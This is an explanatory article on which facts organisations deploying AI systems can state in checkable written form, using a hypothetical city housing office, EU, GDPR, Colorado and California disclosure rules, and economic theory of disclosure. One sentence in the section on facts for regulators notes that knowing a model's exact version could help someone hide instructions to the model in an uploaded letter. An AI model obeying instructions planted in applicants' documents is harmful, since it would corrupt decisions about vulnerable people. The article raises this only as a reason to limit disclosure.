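# What Facts an Organisation Using AI Should Be Able to State in Writing

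## What a deployer is, and what makes a written fact checkable

Many organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions that affect other people. Employers use it to screen job applicants, hospitals to sort referrals, and public agencies to process claims, often with software bought from someone else. Customers, journalists, regulators and courts can ask these organisations to state in writing what the system is and how staff use it. Governments and researchers have designed several kinds of document for this purpose. Anyone who drafts one has to choose which facts are worth stating and state them so that a person outside the organisation can check whether they are true.

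### Deployers and providers

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, gives different duties to providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not anyone pays for it. It defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* (2026), a law firm's briefing for businesses, states that deployers include companies that buy or license a tool and use it in their daily work. An organisation that builds a system and then uses it is both a provider and a deployer. The Act's preamble, on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 13* page, notes that the use of a system may affect people other than the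 deployer.

In a hypothetical case, a city housing office receives more applications for emergency housing than its caseworkers can read in a day, so it buys a product from a software company. The product uses a large language model, a program that generates text from patterns it learned in training, which another company developed and rents out over the internet. For each application, the product writes a half-page summary and proposes a place in the queue, and a caseworker then decides. The city is the deployer, the software company is the provider of the system (and the city's vendor), and the company that developed the model is the provider of the model. A family that is sleeping in a car, and whose doctor's letter the summary left out, has the most to lose but holds none of these roles.

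The housing office is responsible for that queue, but it may know very little about the product behind it. In *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, Brauneis and Goodman describe sending forty-two open records requests to public bodies in 23 US states about six predictive programs. Almost none of the requests produced what they considered meaningful transparency. Overly broad trade secrecy claims were part of the reason, though Brauneis and Goodman thought secrecy over source code mattered less than people assume, because outsiders can usually do without the code. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the same study that the agencies could not disclose some basic information, such as what data the developers had trained a system on, because they never had it.

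Some of this ignorance begins at purchase. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees in seven US cities. Vendors often volunteered nothing, and one team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor the risk that it would give wrong answers. When employees did ask, vendors cited intellectual property and refused to disclose, among other things, whether they would train their models on the city's data. Much of the AI never went through formal purchasing, because staff could put a cheap tool on a government purchasing card, accept a donated one or join another government's contract. Vendors also added AI features to software that cities already had under contract, and six of the 19 employees described struggling to switch such features off. An organisation that acquires AI in these ways may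 not know that it is a deployer.

The sample leans towards large cities, which the researchers reached through their own contacts, and it includes no vendors. Some vendors were open about their products' limits, however. Buyers also learn more when they are able to refuse a purchase. One city, whose policy made an AI review compulsory, abandoned a purchase when the vendor called basic performance information proprietary.

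A deployer with bargaining power would still have gaps in what it could find out. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) gives the example of a program that reads résumés and shows no bias when tested alone, but contributes to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off score. The paper argues that no single party could audit the whole system even if all of them cooperated, though it relies on existing literature and three laws rather than new measurements. With language models, each company in the chain can also add its own system prompt, a set of standing instructions that accompanies whatever the user types, and each sees only the prompt it wrote (*Position is Power*, 2025). If the housing office's vendor had told the model to keep summaries under 200 words,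 caseworkers would notice that medical letters were being left out but not know why. Components can also change while the system is running, which *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) lists among the obstacles to auditing such chains.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why users may not learn of a risk. Suppliers may withhold the information, probably for commercial reasons; they may not know of the risk themselves; or the risk may arise only when someone combines the parts and uses them. A contract can help with the first problem but does little for the other two. How people see their own responsibilities also matters. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites earlier interviews in which engineers took responsibility only for the component they were working on.

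Vendors, in turn, see little of how a tool performs once a customer has it. The housing office knows how often its caseworkers overrule the proposed ranking, but the software company may not. So a deployer's written statement will contain some facts that its own staff can vouch for and others that it repeats on the vendor's word, and it should make clear to readers which are which.

### Five kinds of document

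An algorithmic impact assessment is a questionnaire or report on the likely effects of an automated system, which the deployer usually completes before using the system. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, a Canadian federal department answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation at the start of the design phase, repeats the assessment before launch, and publishes the final results. Officials who do not know an answer are told to pick the option with the lowest score, which on a risk question makes the system look safer.

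The developer of a model writes a model card for whoever may use the model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which proposed the format, describes a short document giving test results under various conditions and for various groups of people, for example by age, race or sex. The card covers the model, but the developer cannot know in advance what a particular housing office will do with it.

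In a procurement questionnaire, the buyer writes the questions and the vendor answers them before the sale, so that purchasing and technical staff can compare products. A prominent American example is the AI FactSheet of the GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments. It has 23 open-ended questions, and more than 300 public bodies use it, according to Kuehnert and colleagues.

An audit standard is a published set of criteria that an auditor uses to examine a system or an organisation, usually one that already exists. Legislators, standards bodies and audit firms write these criteria for auditors and for the people who rely on audit reports. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) want every criterion to be a condition that the auditor can observe or verify, so that the audit ends in a definite result such as pass or fail,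 rather than the list of risks that an impact assessment produces.

A public register is a list of the AI systems that a government or its agencies use. Officials compile it from what agencies report. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat launched one for the federal government in November 2025. Individual impact assessments, such as the one for a mental health benefit for veterans, appear on the *Open Government Portal*, a general catalogue of official data. Australian agencies instead publish short transparency statements on their own websites.

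### A test for a written fact

A reader can test any sentence in these documents by asking whether evidence could show it to be false. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements on which evidence and argument can bear. One of its examples of what AI developers might promise is "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified." That can be shown to be false if the protocols exist and somebody can see what happened to the data. It would be much harder to show that a developer had broken a promise to act in line with society's interests, because almost any conduct could be said to fit it.

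A claim in a deployer's statement is checkable if it is specific enough to be false, if an outsider (anyone who did not write the statement) can obtain evidence on it, and if someone has a reason to check it and the legal or practical standing to demand an answer.

Suppose the housing office writes that caseworkers changed the proposed ranking in 11.5% of cases last quarter. The figure is specific, but an outsider can't check it if the software overwrites the original ranking whenever a caseworker edits it. Even if the software keeps a log, the figure can stay wrong for years if nobody has a reason to ask for the log. This happens with real documents. Kuehnert and colleagues note that the GovAI Coalition reviews completed FactSheets mainly for completeness and leaves each government to judge the answers for itself.

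Most readers of a public statement will never check it themselves. They rely on the chance that somebody else would have caught a falsehood. If nobody examines the claim, their trust has no basis, even if the claim is checkable in principle.

### Who can look, and how far

Outsiders differ greatly in what they can get hold of. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, sort them by technical access. Users, researchers and civil society groups have black-box access: they can feed a system inputs and watch the outputs. Independent auditors usually have grey-box access, which lets them assess documentation and run tests under controlled conditions. Regulators have that or white-box access, which extends to the inner workings. Adding buyers and courts, and applying the scheme to the housing office, gives this order from least access to most:

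| Outsider | What they can obtain | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | The public page, the decision letter and, in many places, their own file | No view of other cases or of how the queue formed |
| Journalist or researcher | The same page, plus interviews and replies to records requests | The office may hold no record, or may withhold it |
| Buyer, such as another city considering the product | The vendor's answers, a demonstration, draft contract terms | The vendor can decline to answer |
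| Auditor | Documents, logs, staff interviews and supervised tests | The terms of the engagement |
| Regulator | Documents and logs on legal demand, sometimes the system itself | Staff, technical skill and jurisdiction |
| Court | Documents and sworn testimony from both the city and the vendor | Someone has to sue first |

The order is rough, since a researcher in a state with a strong records law may learn more than a small town that is thinking of buying. In this case the public lacks even black-box access, because only caseworkers can open the tool, so a researcher cannot submit a hundred fictitious families to see how it ranks them.

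Access to the model itself matters less here than access to documents and records. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to documentation, code, deployment details and the results of internal tests. An auditor who wants to know how often caseworkers overrule the ranking, or where an applicant's medical letter goes, needs logs and contracts. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would not help with either question.

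People can lack the standing to check a fact even when the evidence is within reach. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) reports that New York University researchers studying how Facebook delivers advertisements received a cease-and-desist order, and that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that audits starting with very little access can still build momentum for more.

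The people with the most reason to check a fact tend to have the least access to the evidence. The family in the car can see little beyond the public page, the decision letter and perhaps its own file. A court can compel almost anything, but only once somebody brings a case, and that person must first know, or at least suspect, that software ranked the application. A plain public page therefore matters even for facts that only a judge could establish, because people can learn from it what they might ask a judge to look into.

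### From a slogan to eight facts

Suppose the housing office now publishes this: "We use AI responsibly, with human oversight." The statement fails at the first step because no log could show it to be false, whether staff reread every file or approve every ranking unread.

Here is the same office on the same system, in eight facts. All the details are invented.

1. Task and decisions affected: caseworkers use the system to summarise applications for emergency housing and to propose their order in the queue. It affects how soon a caseworker reads an application. It does not decide who is eligible.
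2. Provider, model version and date of last change: the statement names the software company, the company whose model it rents, and the exact version identifier. The version last changed on 14 October 2026, according to a letter from the vendor.
3. Data flow: the full application, including medical letters, goes to the software company and on to the model company. By contract both delete it within 30 days, and neither may train models on it.
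4. Human oversight points and override rate: a caseworker can edit the summary and move the application up or down before anyone acts on it. From July to September 2026 caseworkers changed the proposed position of 212 out of 1,840 applications, or 11.5%.
5. Test results on local cases: in June 2026 two caseworkers compared 300 summaries with the original applications from this city. In 21 of them (7%) the summary left out something that should have affected priority.
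6. Accountable official: the deputy director of housing, by name, with a telephone number.
7. Incident channel and reply time: anyone can report a mistake by post, by telephone or through a web form, and a named team replies within five working days.
8. Date of the statement: 1 December 2026.

The dates show that the override rate and the local test both predate the change of 14 October, so they describe a model version that the office no longer runs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. The warning is about the companies that build the most capable models, but it also applies to a housing office that rents one.

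Some of these facts are easier to check than others. An applicant can test the seventh by reporting a mistake and counting the days, and the sixth by making a phone call. For the second and third, the office is largely repeating what its vendor told it. A buyer could ask the vendor the same questions, but confirming that a company deleted a letter on the thirtieth day would take an auditor with access to its servers, or a court order. The fourth is easy to count if the logs exist, but hard to interpret, because a low override rate could result from an accurate system or from tired caseworkers clicking "accept". The fifth relies on the office's assessment of its own work.

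The list deliberately omits source code and a description of the model's training data, which a housing office could seldom supply. It also omits the larger question of whether software should rank homeless families at all, so a city could state all eight facts truthfully about a system it ought to switch off. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged a similar limit in their own 2020 proposals for AI developers, writing that "not all important claims admit verification".

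The eight facts are a proposal, and any of them could fail. If deployers cannot get a version identifier from their vendors, they will leave the second fact blank or copy it from marketing material. If reviewers mostly follow the machine whatever it proposes, an override rate may reassure people who should be worried. The seventh fact will provide only an address if nobody reads the messages sent to the incident channel.

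## What the law requires deployers to write down

Laws in Europe and the United States require deployers to record certain facts, but not always to disclose them to the public or the people affected. Some facts must go in a public register or in a letter to the affected person. Others go only to a regulator or stay in the organisation's own files.

### What the provider must pass on

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and AI for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and access to public benefits. Deployers of these systems depend on the provider's instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the provider must give its identity and contact details, the system's intended purpose, the accuracy it found in testing, and any known circumstances that could lower that accuracy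 or create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must report performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate". The instructions must also cover human oversight measures, changes the provider planned in advance, maintenance and software updates and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs.

The list does not require a software company that builds its product on a rented model to tell the housing office whose model it uses, or which version. Article 25, reproduced verbatim as amended in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing what information and technical access the suppliers will give. The city is not a party to that agreement, so it would have to secure the second of its eight facts through its own contract.

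A city can also become a provider without meaning to. Under Article 25, a deployer that makes a general-purpose system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the provider's obligations. If housing staff bought a general chatbot on a purchasing card and used it to rank applications, the city might have to produce the documentation it would otherwise have received. The chatbot's original provider would have to help, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

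### What European deployers must record and disclose

| Duty on the deployer under the AI Act | Who outside receives the fact |
|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions and assign competent overseers (Article 26) | Nobody, unless an authority investigates |
| Keep the system's logs for at least six months (Article 26) | Regulator, on request |
| Tell people that a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them, and tell workers before using one at work (Article 26) | Affected people and workers |
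| Assess the effects on fundamental rights (Article 27) | Regulator |
| Register the use, if the deployer is a public body (Article 49) | Public, except for policing, migration and border systems |
| Announce emotion recognition, and label deepfakes and some AI-written text (Article 50) | Whoever encounters the system or the content |

Deployers only have to tell affected people that they are subject to the system. This duty also covers systems that merely assist with a decision, so the family in the car would receive the notice even though a caseworker decides. To learn more, the family would have to ask. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists a detailed explanation on request, under Article 86, among deployers' duties.

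The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 comes closest to the eight facts. The deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what specific harms they risk. It must also describe the human oversight measures and what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. The deployer writes the assessment before first use and must update it when something changes, but no item requires the deployer to report results, such as how often staff have overruled the system. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that score people's credit or price life and health insurance. A private employer that screens résumés does not have to do the assessment, although hiring is a high-risk use.

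The deployer sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. Whether the public sees any of them depends on the type of deployer. The law firm Steptoe notes that only public bodies and those acting for them must register, though others may do so voluntarily. A bank can therefore share its assessment of its credit-scoring system with the regulator alone. According to the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page, a city's entry consists of contact details, a link to the provider's entry, and summaries of the fundamental rights assessment and any data protection assessment. The city writes those summaries itself, and the annex sets no minimum content for them. Canadian federal departments, by contrast, publish the final results of their assessments.

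The provider's entry may be more useful to a journalist. It includes the system's trade name and any other reference needed to trace it, its purpose, a concise description of its data and operating logic, and the instructions for use. A reader could look up the accuracy figures the vendor gave the city, although these would come from the vendor's own tests and might be a poor guide to accuracy on this city's applications. Police, migration, asylum and border systems go into a non-public part of the database. *Annex II*, from the civil liberties monitoring group Statewatch, marks the fields that do not apply to these systems.

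These requirements apply only if the system counts as high-risk, and the provider is the first to judge that. The Act's list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services. The housing office's first fact is that its product does not decide eligibility, and the vendor might argue that a tool for ordering a queue poses no significant risk. A provider that claims this exemption must still register, but the entry is now shorter. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, still requires the provider to name the legal condition it relies on but no longer requires a summary of its reasons, which national authorities can request. The public can therefore see that a vendor has claimed the exemption but has little basis for judging the claim.

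The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, mainly affects deployers by delaying their high-risk duties. These were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including hiring and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reasons given in the preamble are late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The postponement covers the parts of the Act that contain Articles 13, 26 and 27. Article 49, on registration, is in a different part, but the definition of a high-risk system is also postponed, so public bodies will probably have little to register before the new dates.

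If a vendor has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the Act as adopted in 2024 ended this exemption on 2 August 2030. To tell whether the exemption still holds for a product built on a rented language model, a regulator might need to know when the vendor replaced the model and how much that changed the product.

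Article 50 has bound deployers since 2 August 2026, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald, AI-written text on matters of public interest needs no label if a person has genuinely reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. A reader cannot tell from the text whether that review took place. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, says a chatbot's provider must make it disclose that it is AI. None of these rules would affect the housing office, because only caseworkers read its summaries.

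### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to these deployers across the EU since 2018 whenever they handle personal data. An organisation must generally keep a record of why it processes the data, what kinds of data and people are involved, who receives the data, any transfers outside the EU and, where possible, the time limits for deletion. This record covers most of the housing office's third fact. The data protection authority can demand the record, but the public has no general right to see it.

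The organisation must give people whose data it collects some of the same information, including how long it will keep the data and who will receive it. It may describe recipients by category, so the privacy notice could list "software suppliers" without naming either company.

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision and about its likely consequences. The right is clearest when software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. The housing office could argue that its decisions fall outside that category because caseworkers are involved, but the argument might fail if they rely heavily on the proposed ranking. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it.

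### Colorado and California

From 1 January 2027, two American states are due to require deployers to tell people about automated decisions. One is Colorado, where Governor Jared Polis signed *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) on 14 May. The law relies mainly on notices and individual rights, and it replaces a 2024 statute that never took effect. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) lists impact assessments and risk-management programmes among the earlier statute's requirements that legislators dropped.

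The law covers technology whose output materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, essential government services and several other matters. The deployer must give notice beforehand, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what role the technology played. It must also explain how to correct personal data and ask for human review. Finally, it must offer a simple way to request the system's name, version number, developer and sources of personal data.

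Of these regimes, only Colorado's expressly requires deployers to give an affected person a version number. The deployer must provide it only to the extent that the developer has supplied the information, and the number may identify the vendor's product while the model behind it changes. But developers must notify deployers of updates that are likely to affect the system's output in ways relevant to its intended use, so the city should learn of a significant change of model even if the product's version number stays the same.

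The bill excludes tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. The housing product also ranks applications, which probably brings it within the law. If the city had bought only the summaries, it would owe no notice, even though a summary left out the family's medical letter. It is also debatable whether a city is "a person doing business in Colorado" and whether a low place in a queue is an "adverse outcome", meaning a decision that denies, ends or materially restricts access to a service.

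The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page lists a hearing on the draft rules on 26 October 2026 and a 1 January deadline for the final ones. Lawyers disagree about whether the law would still take effect if the office misses that deadline. Davis Polk tre, as a firm, the law's start as conditional on the rules, while Husch Blackwell, on its blog Byte Back (2026), expects the core duties to apply regardless. The bill's text supports Husch Blackwell's reading, because its effective-date clause contains no such condition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) mentions a pending court challenge by the AI company xAI that might delay the start.

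California's rules, made under its consumer privacy act, cover fewer deployers. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they bind only businesses above certain thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in annual revenue or personal information on 100,000 consumers or households. Those businesses must disclose more in advance than Colorado's deployers. Their notice must cover the categories of personal information that affect the output, how the business uses the output, what part a human plays, and the alternative process for anyone who opts out. After the decision, a person can ask for the output. These duties apply only when the technology makes a significant decision without human involvement. They do not apply if a reviewer understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision.

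Claiming human involvement removes the duty to disclose in California, and it can do the same for automated decisions under the GDPR and for AI-written text under Article 50 of the EU AI Act. Even if the claim is false, the affected person gets no notice that would prompt them to question it.

Colorado's October draft puts more of the burden on the deployer. It presumes that an output influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome is consistent with it, though the deployer can offer evidence to the contrary. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, objects that this confuses correlation with causation, since a trained reviewer may reach the same answer independently. The objection is fair for any single case, but a deployer could answer the presumption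 by recording the reviewer's provisional decision before showing the output, and the rule would give deployers a reason to do so.

### Facts for regulators only

Some limits on disclosure are deliberate. The October draft would require deployers to name each source of personal data, such as a particular broker, school or court, and to give people their final scores on request. Crenshaw wants deployers to name categories of source instead, arguing that high-volume deployers may be unable to trace every source without creating fraud, security or trade-secret problems. Crenshaw also warns that people could use a disclosed score to work out a model's logic. The housing office could face a similar problem. If applicants learned which phrases moved an application up the queue, some would add them, and knowing the exact model version might help someone hide instructions to the model in an uploaded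 letter. These arguments are much weaker against publishing an override rate or an address for complaints.

Consumer groups think the draft already concedes too much. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other organisations told the attorney general that deployers could use some of its provisions to evade responsibility. When a fact goes only to a regulator, the public also has to trust the regulator to check it. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and it gives affected people no new right to sue. The General Assembly set aside $46,190 for the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming an additional 0.4 of a full-time post. The law will be in force for only half of that year, but doubling the sum to cover a full year would still fund less than one full-time post.

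A Colorado deployer that withholds a trade secret must tell the consumer that it has done so. The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2025, in a case about a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy in response to a GDPR request must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to the information, and the secret stays protected in the meantime.

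### The eight facts under each law

The table shows who would receive each of the housing office's facts under each law, if that law applied. The AI Act column describes the position from December 2027. California's rules would not apply to a city, so that column assumes a large private landlord that ranks applicants with no human reviewer. The Colorado entries apply after an adverse outcome. "Person" means the affected person.

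| Fact | AI Act | GDPR | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Task and decisions affected | Public, partly in summary | Person: purpose of processing | Person | Person, before use |
| 2. Provider, model version, last change | Public: provider and product, but not necessarily the model version or date | Person: perhaps the vendor's name | Person, on request: developer and version | Not required |
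| 3. Data flow | Public: summary of any data protection assessment | Person: recipients and retention; regulator: fuller record | Person, on request: types and sources of data | Person: categories of data that affect the output |
| 4. Oversight points and override rate | Regulator: oversight points, with a public summary; nobody: rate | Not required | Person: how to obtain human review; nobody: rate | Person: the human's role, if any; nobody: rate |
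| 5. Local test results | Not required; the vendor's own accuracy figures are public | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| 6. Accountable official | Public: whoever submitted the entry | Person: data protection contact | Not required | Not required |
| 7. Incident channel and reply time | Regulator: complaint arrangements | Person: how to complain to the authority | Person: how to seek correction or review | Person: how to opt out or appeal |
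| 8. Date of the statement | Not required, though the entry must stay current | Not required | Not required | Not required |

No regime in the table requires a deployer to publish an override rate or the results of a test on its own cases, although New York City's Local Law 144 does require employers to publish the results of bias audits of hiring tools. Most of the required items are descriptions, which are easier to produce than measurements and harder to prove wrong.

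A city might still be able to calculate an override rate from records it must keep anyway. Colorado requires deployers to keep records reasonably necessary to show compliance for three years. The AI Act requires them to keep logs for at least six months, but only logs that the system generates automatically and the deployer controls. If caseworkers changed the ranking in a separate program, or the vendor held the logs, the housing office could fully comply with the AI Act's rule and still be unable to state its fourth fact.

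## What theory predicts about disclosure

The laws described so far do not require deployers to publish an override rate or the results of a test on their own cases, so the public will usually see these figures only if deployers volunteer them. Economists have long studied a similar problem in markets, where a seller knows how good its product is, buyers do not, and the seller decides how much to reveal.

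### The unravelling argument

Two papers from 1981 concluded that, under certain conditions, sellers will reveal nearly everything without any law requiring it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a box that could hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may be vague or silent but cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards and enforce a guarantee. If the seller promises "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty.

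We can apply the same reasoning to deployers. Suppose five cities use the same kind of housing product, and a state fund pays more to the cities whose summaries it believes are more complete. Each city has tested its summaries and knows what share left out nothing important: 97% in city A, 92% in B, 86% in C, 75% in D and 60% in E. The fund knows the five figures but not which city each belongs to. As long as no city discloses its figure, the fund treats them all as average.

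| City that publishes | Its result | What the fund then expects of each silent city |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 82.0% |
| A | 97% | 78.3% |
| B | 92% | 73.7% |
| C | 86% | 67.5% |
| D | 75% | 60.0% |

City A publishes because 97% is better than the 82% the fund would otherwise assume. That lowers the average result of the cities still silent, which gives B a reason to publish, then C, then D. Even D, with a poor result, gains by showing that it is not E. City E can stay silent, but the fund now knows its result anyway. Economists call this process unravelling.

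Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who may withhold facts about a product but may not misstate them. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman leaves out is unfavourable, so the salesman's best policy is to leave nothing out. Grossman concluded that if disclosure costs nothing, a law against lying makes a law requiring disclosure unnecessary. But he wrote that the result fails when disclosure is costly, and told readers to treat the policy conclusion "with extreme caution".

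### Why deployers may stay silent

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economic research, lists eight assumptions behind unravelling and notes that the process can fail if any one is wrong. At least three are doubtful for AI deployers: that verification is free, that the audience is paying attention, and that the deployer knows the facts.

Checking a housing office's figure means paying someone to reread applications and compare them with the summaries. Suppose each city had to pay for that check itself, and the expense mattered to it as much as a drop of ten percentage points in the fund's estimate of its figure. Cities A, B and C would still publish. City D would end up with the equivalent of 65% if it published and 67.5% if it stayed silent, so it would stay silent, as would City E.

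For the prediction to hold, the deployer must also lose something by staying silent. The state fund in the example notices which cities have published and pays them accordingly, but a homeless family cannot apply to city A instead, and may not know that software is involved. Even people who can choose often miss the information. Dranove and Jin report that most consumers were unaware of hospital report cards, and that restaurants usually did not disclose their hygiene reports until regulation required it.

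Even attentive readers have limited time. Milgrom shows that when a buyer can take in only some of the facts a salesman could report, the salesman may report just the most favourable ones. This is an argument for a fixed list such as the eight facts, because the deployer then doesn't choose which facts the reader spends time on.

The assumption that deployers know their own results may be the weakest. Suppose five more cities use the housing product and are as accurate on average as the first five, but have never tested it. The fund can't tell a city that has no result from one hiding a bad result. If A, B and C publish, the untested cities raise the average of the seven silent cities to 77.9%, so D, at 75%, does better by staying silent, and E gains even more.

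A badly drafted law could make this worse. Dranove and Jin describe models in which a duty to disclose findings leads sellers to collect less information, as when a drug company limits its studies of side effects. A law that required cities to publish any local test, without requiring them to run one, would give them a reason not to test.

### Claims that nobody can check

Unravelling depends on statements that somebody can verify. Grossman contrasts such statements with a doctor's boast, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to test. Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it costs nothing and nobody can verify it.

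Cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want similar things. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, a worker who tells an employer whether her ability is high or low. If she would be miserable in a job that did not suit her, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays better, she will always claim high ability and the employer learns nothing. Every housing office wants readers to think that it uses AI responsibly, so the claim tells them nothing. Readers can believe a telephone number for complaints, at least if the office wants to hear about mistakes, because giving a wrong number would defeat its own purpose.

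*Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) models communication between two sides whose interests partly agree. The better-informed side reports only a range that contains the truth, and the reports can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from a set of MIT course notes, gives a simple version that can be applied to an office's accuracy score. Suppose the score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the office always wants readers to believe it is 10 points higher than it is. If readers trusted exact figures, every office would add 10 points, so readers could not believe them. The office can credibly convey only whether its score is above or below 30.

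Readers who hear "below 30" will assume 15, the middle of that range, and readers who hear "above 30" will assume 65. An office with a score of exactly 30 wants them to believe 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Offices with lower scores prefer the lower message, and those with higher scores prefer the higher one. If the office wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, readers could no longer believe even this crude message.

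These models may be too pessimistic, since Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts. Many officials would report a bad figure honestly, but an outsider who cannot check a statement cannot tell whether an honest official wrote it.

### When a false statement pays

Most statements about AI systems fall between facts that anyone can check and claims that nobody can test. A deployer can lie, but lying may carry a cost. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, treats verifiable disclosure and cheap talk as two ends of a scale set by that cost, which may come from random audits with penalties, the work of falsifying records or a dislike of lying. Between the two ends, almost everyone exaggerates and readers discount what they read, which hurts honest deployers. If most cities understated how often their summaries left something out, a city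 that truthfully reported 7% would look worse than it was.

For an organisation that cares only about money, a false statement is worthwhile when the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. Suppose the housing office's vendor says it deletes applicants' letters within 30 days but keeps them to improve its product, and keeping them is worth €40,000 to the vendor. If the penalty is €100,000 and the chance of detection is 10%, the expected penalty is €10,000 and the vendor makes an average net gain of €30,000. Lying is profitable as long as the chance of detection is below 40%. If the vendor also had to hand back its gain when caught, that threshold would fall to about 29%.

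Regulators could raise the penalty instead. At a 10% chance of detection, it would have to exceed €400,000 to outweigh a €40,000 gain. The maximum fine for breaking the AI Act's labelling rules is €15 million. If the authority imposed that maximum, a 0.3% chance of detection would be enough to outweigh the same gain.

Detecting a breach usually requires several things to happen. A 10% chance of detection might be the product of a 50% chance that anybody asks about deletion, a 40% chance that the vendor's logs still exist, and a 50% chance that whoever reads them recognises the breach. If the vendor keeps no logs and there is no other evidence, the chance of detection is zero and no fine is large enough to deter a breach. Rules on record-keeping can therefore matter as much as the size of the penalty.

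Similar reasoning applies to carelessness. An office that copies last year's model version into this year's statement may not intend to deceive anyone, but it has little reason to spend staff time checking the version if nobody is likely to notice an error.

### The dispute over mandated disclosure

Legislators can require deployers to disclose facts they will not volunteer, but scholars disagree about how much this achieves. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure usually fails because people do not read or use the information. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argue that it works when the information fits decisions people already make. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that seeing an algorithmic system does not give anyone power over it.

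The low awareness of hospital report cards supports Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument. Dranove and Jin cite research suggesting that the report cards also did harm by encouraging hospitals and doctors to avoid the sickest patients, who would have lowered their scores. A housing office that had to publish an override rate could improve its figure just as easily by having caseworkers make trivial changes to the queue. Grossman adds that very broad disclosure duties lead firms to release an enormous amount of material for fear of lawsuits, which makes the important facts harder to find.

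A disclosure can have an effect even if few consumers read it. A US law passed in 2000 required disclosure of cars' rollover risk, and Dranove and Jin credit it with helping to bring about minimum safety standards five years later. Grossman concedes that a disclosure law may appear useful when buyers have "no idea of what to ask". Most people whose applications pass through an AI system are in that position.

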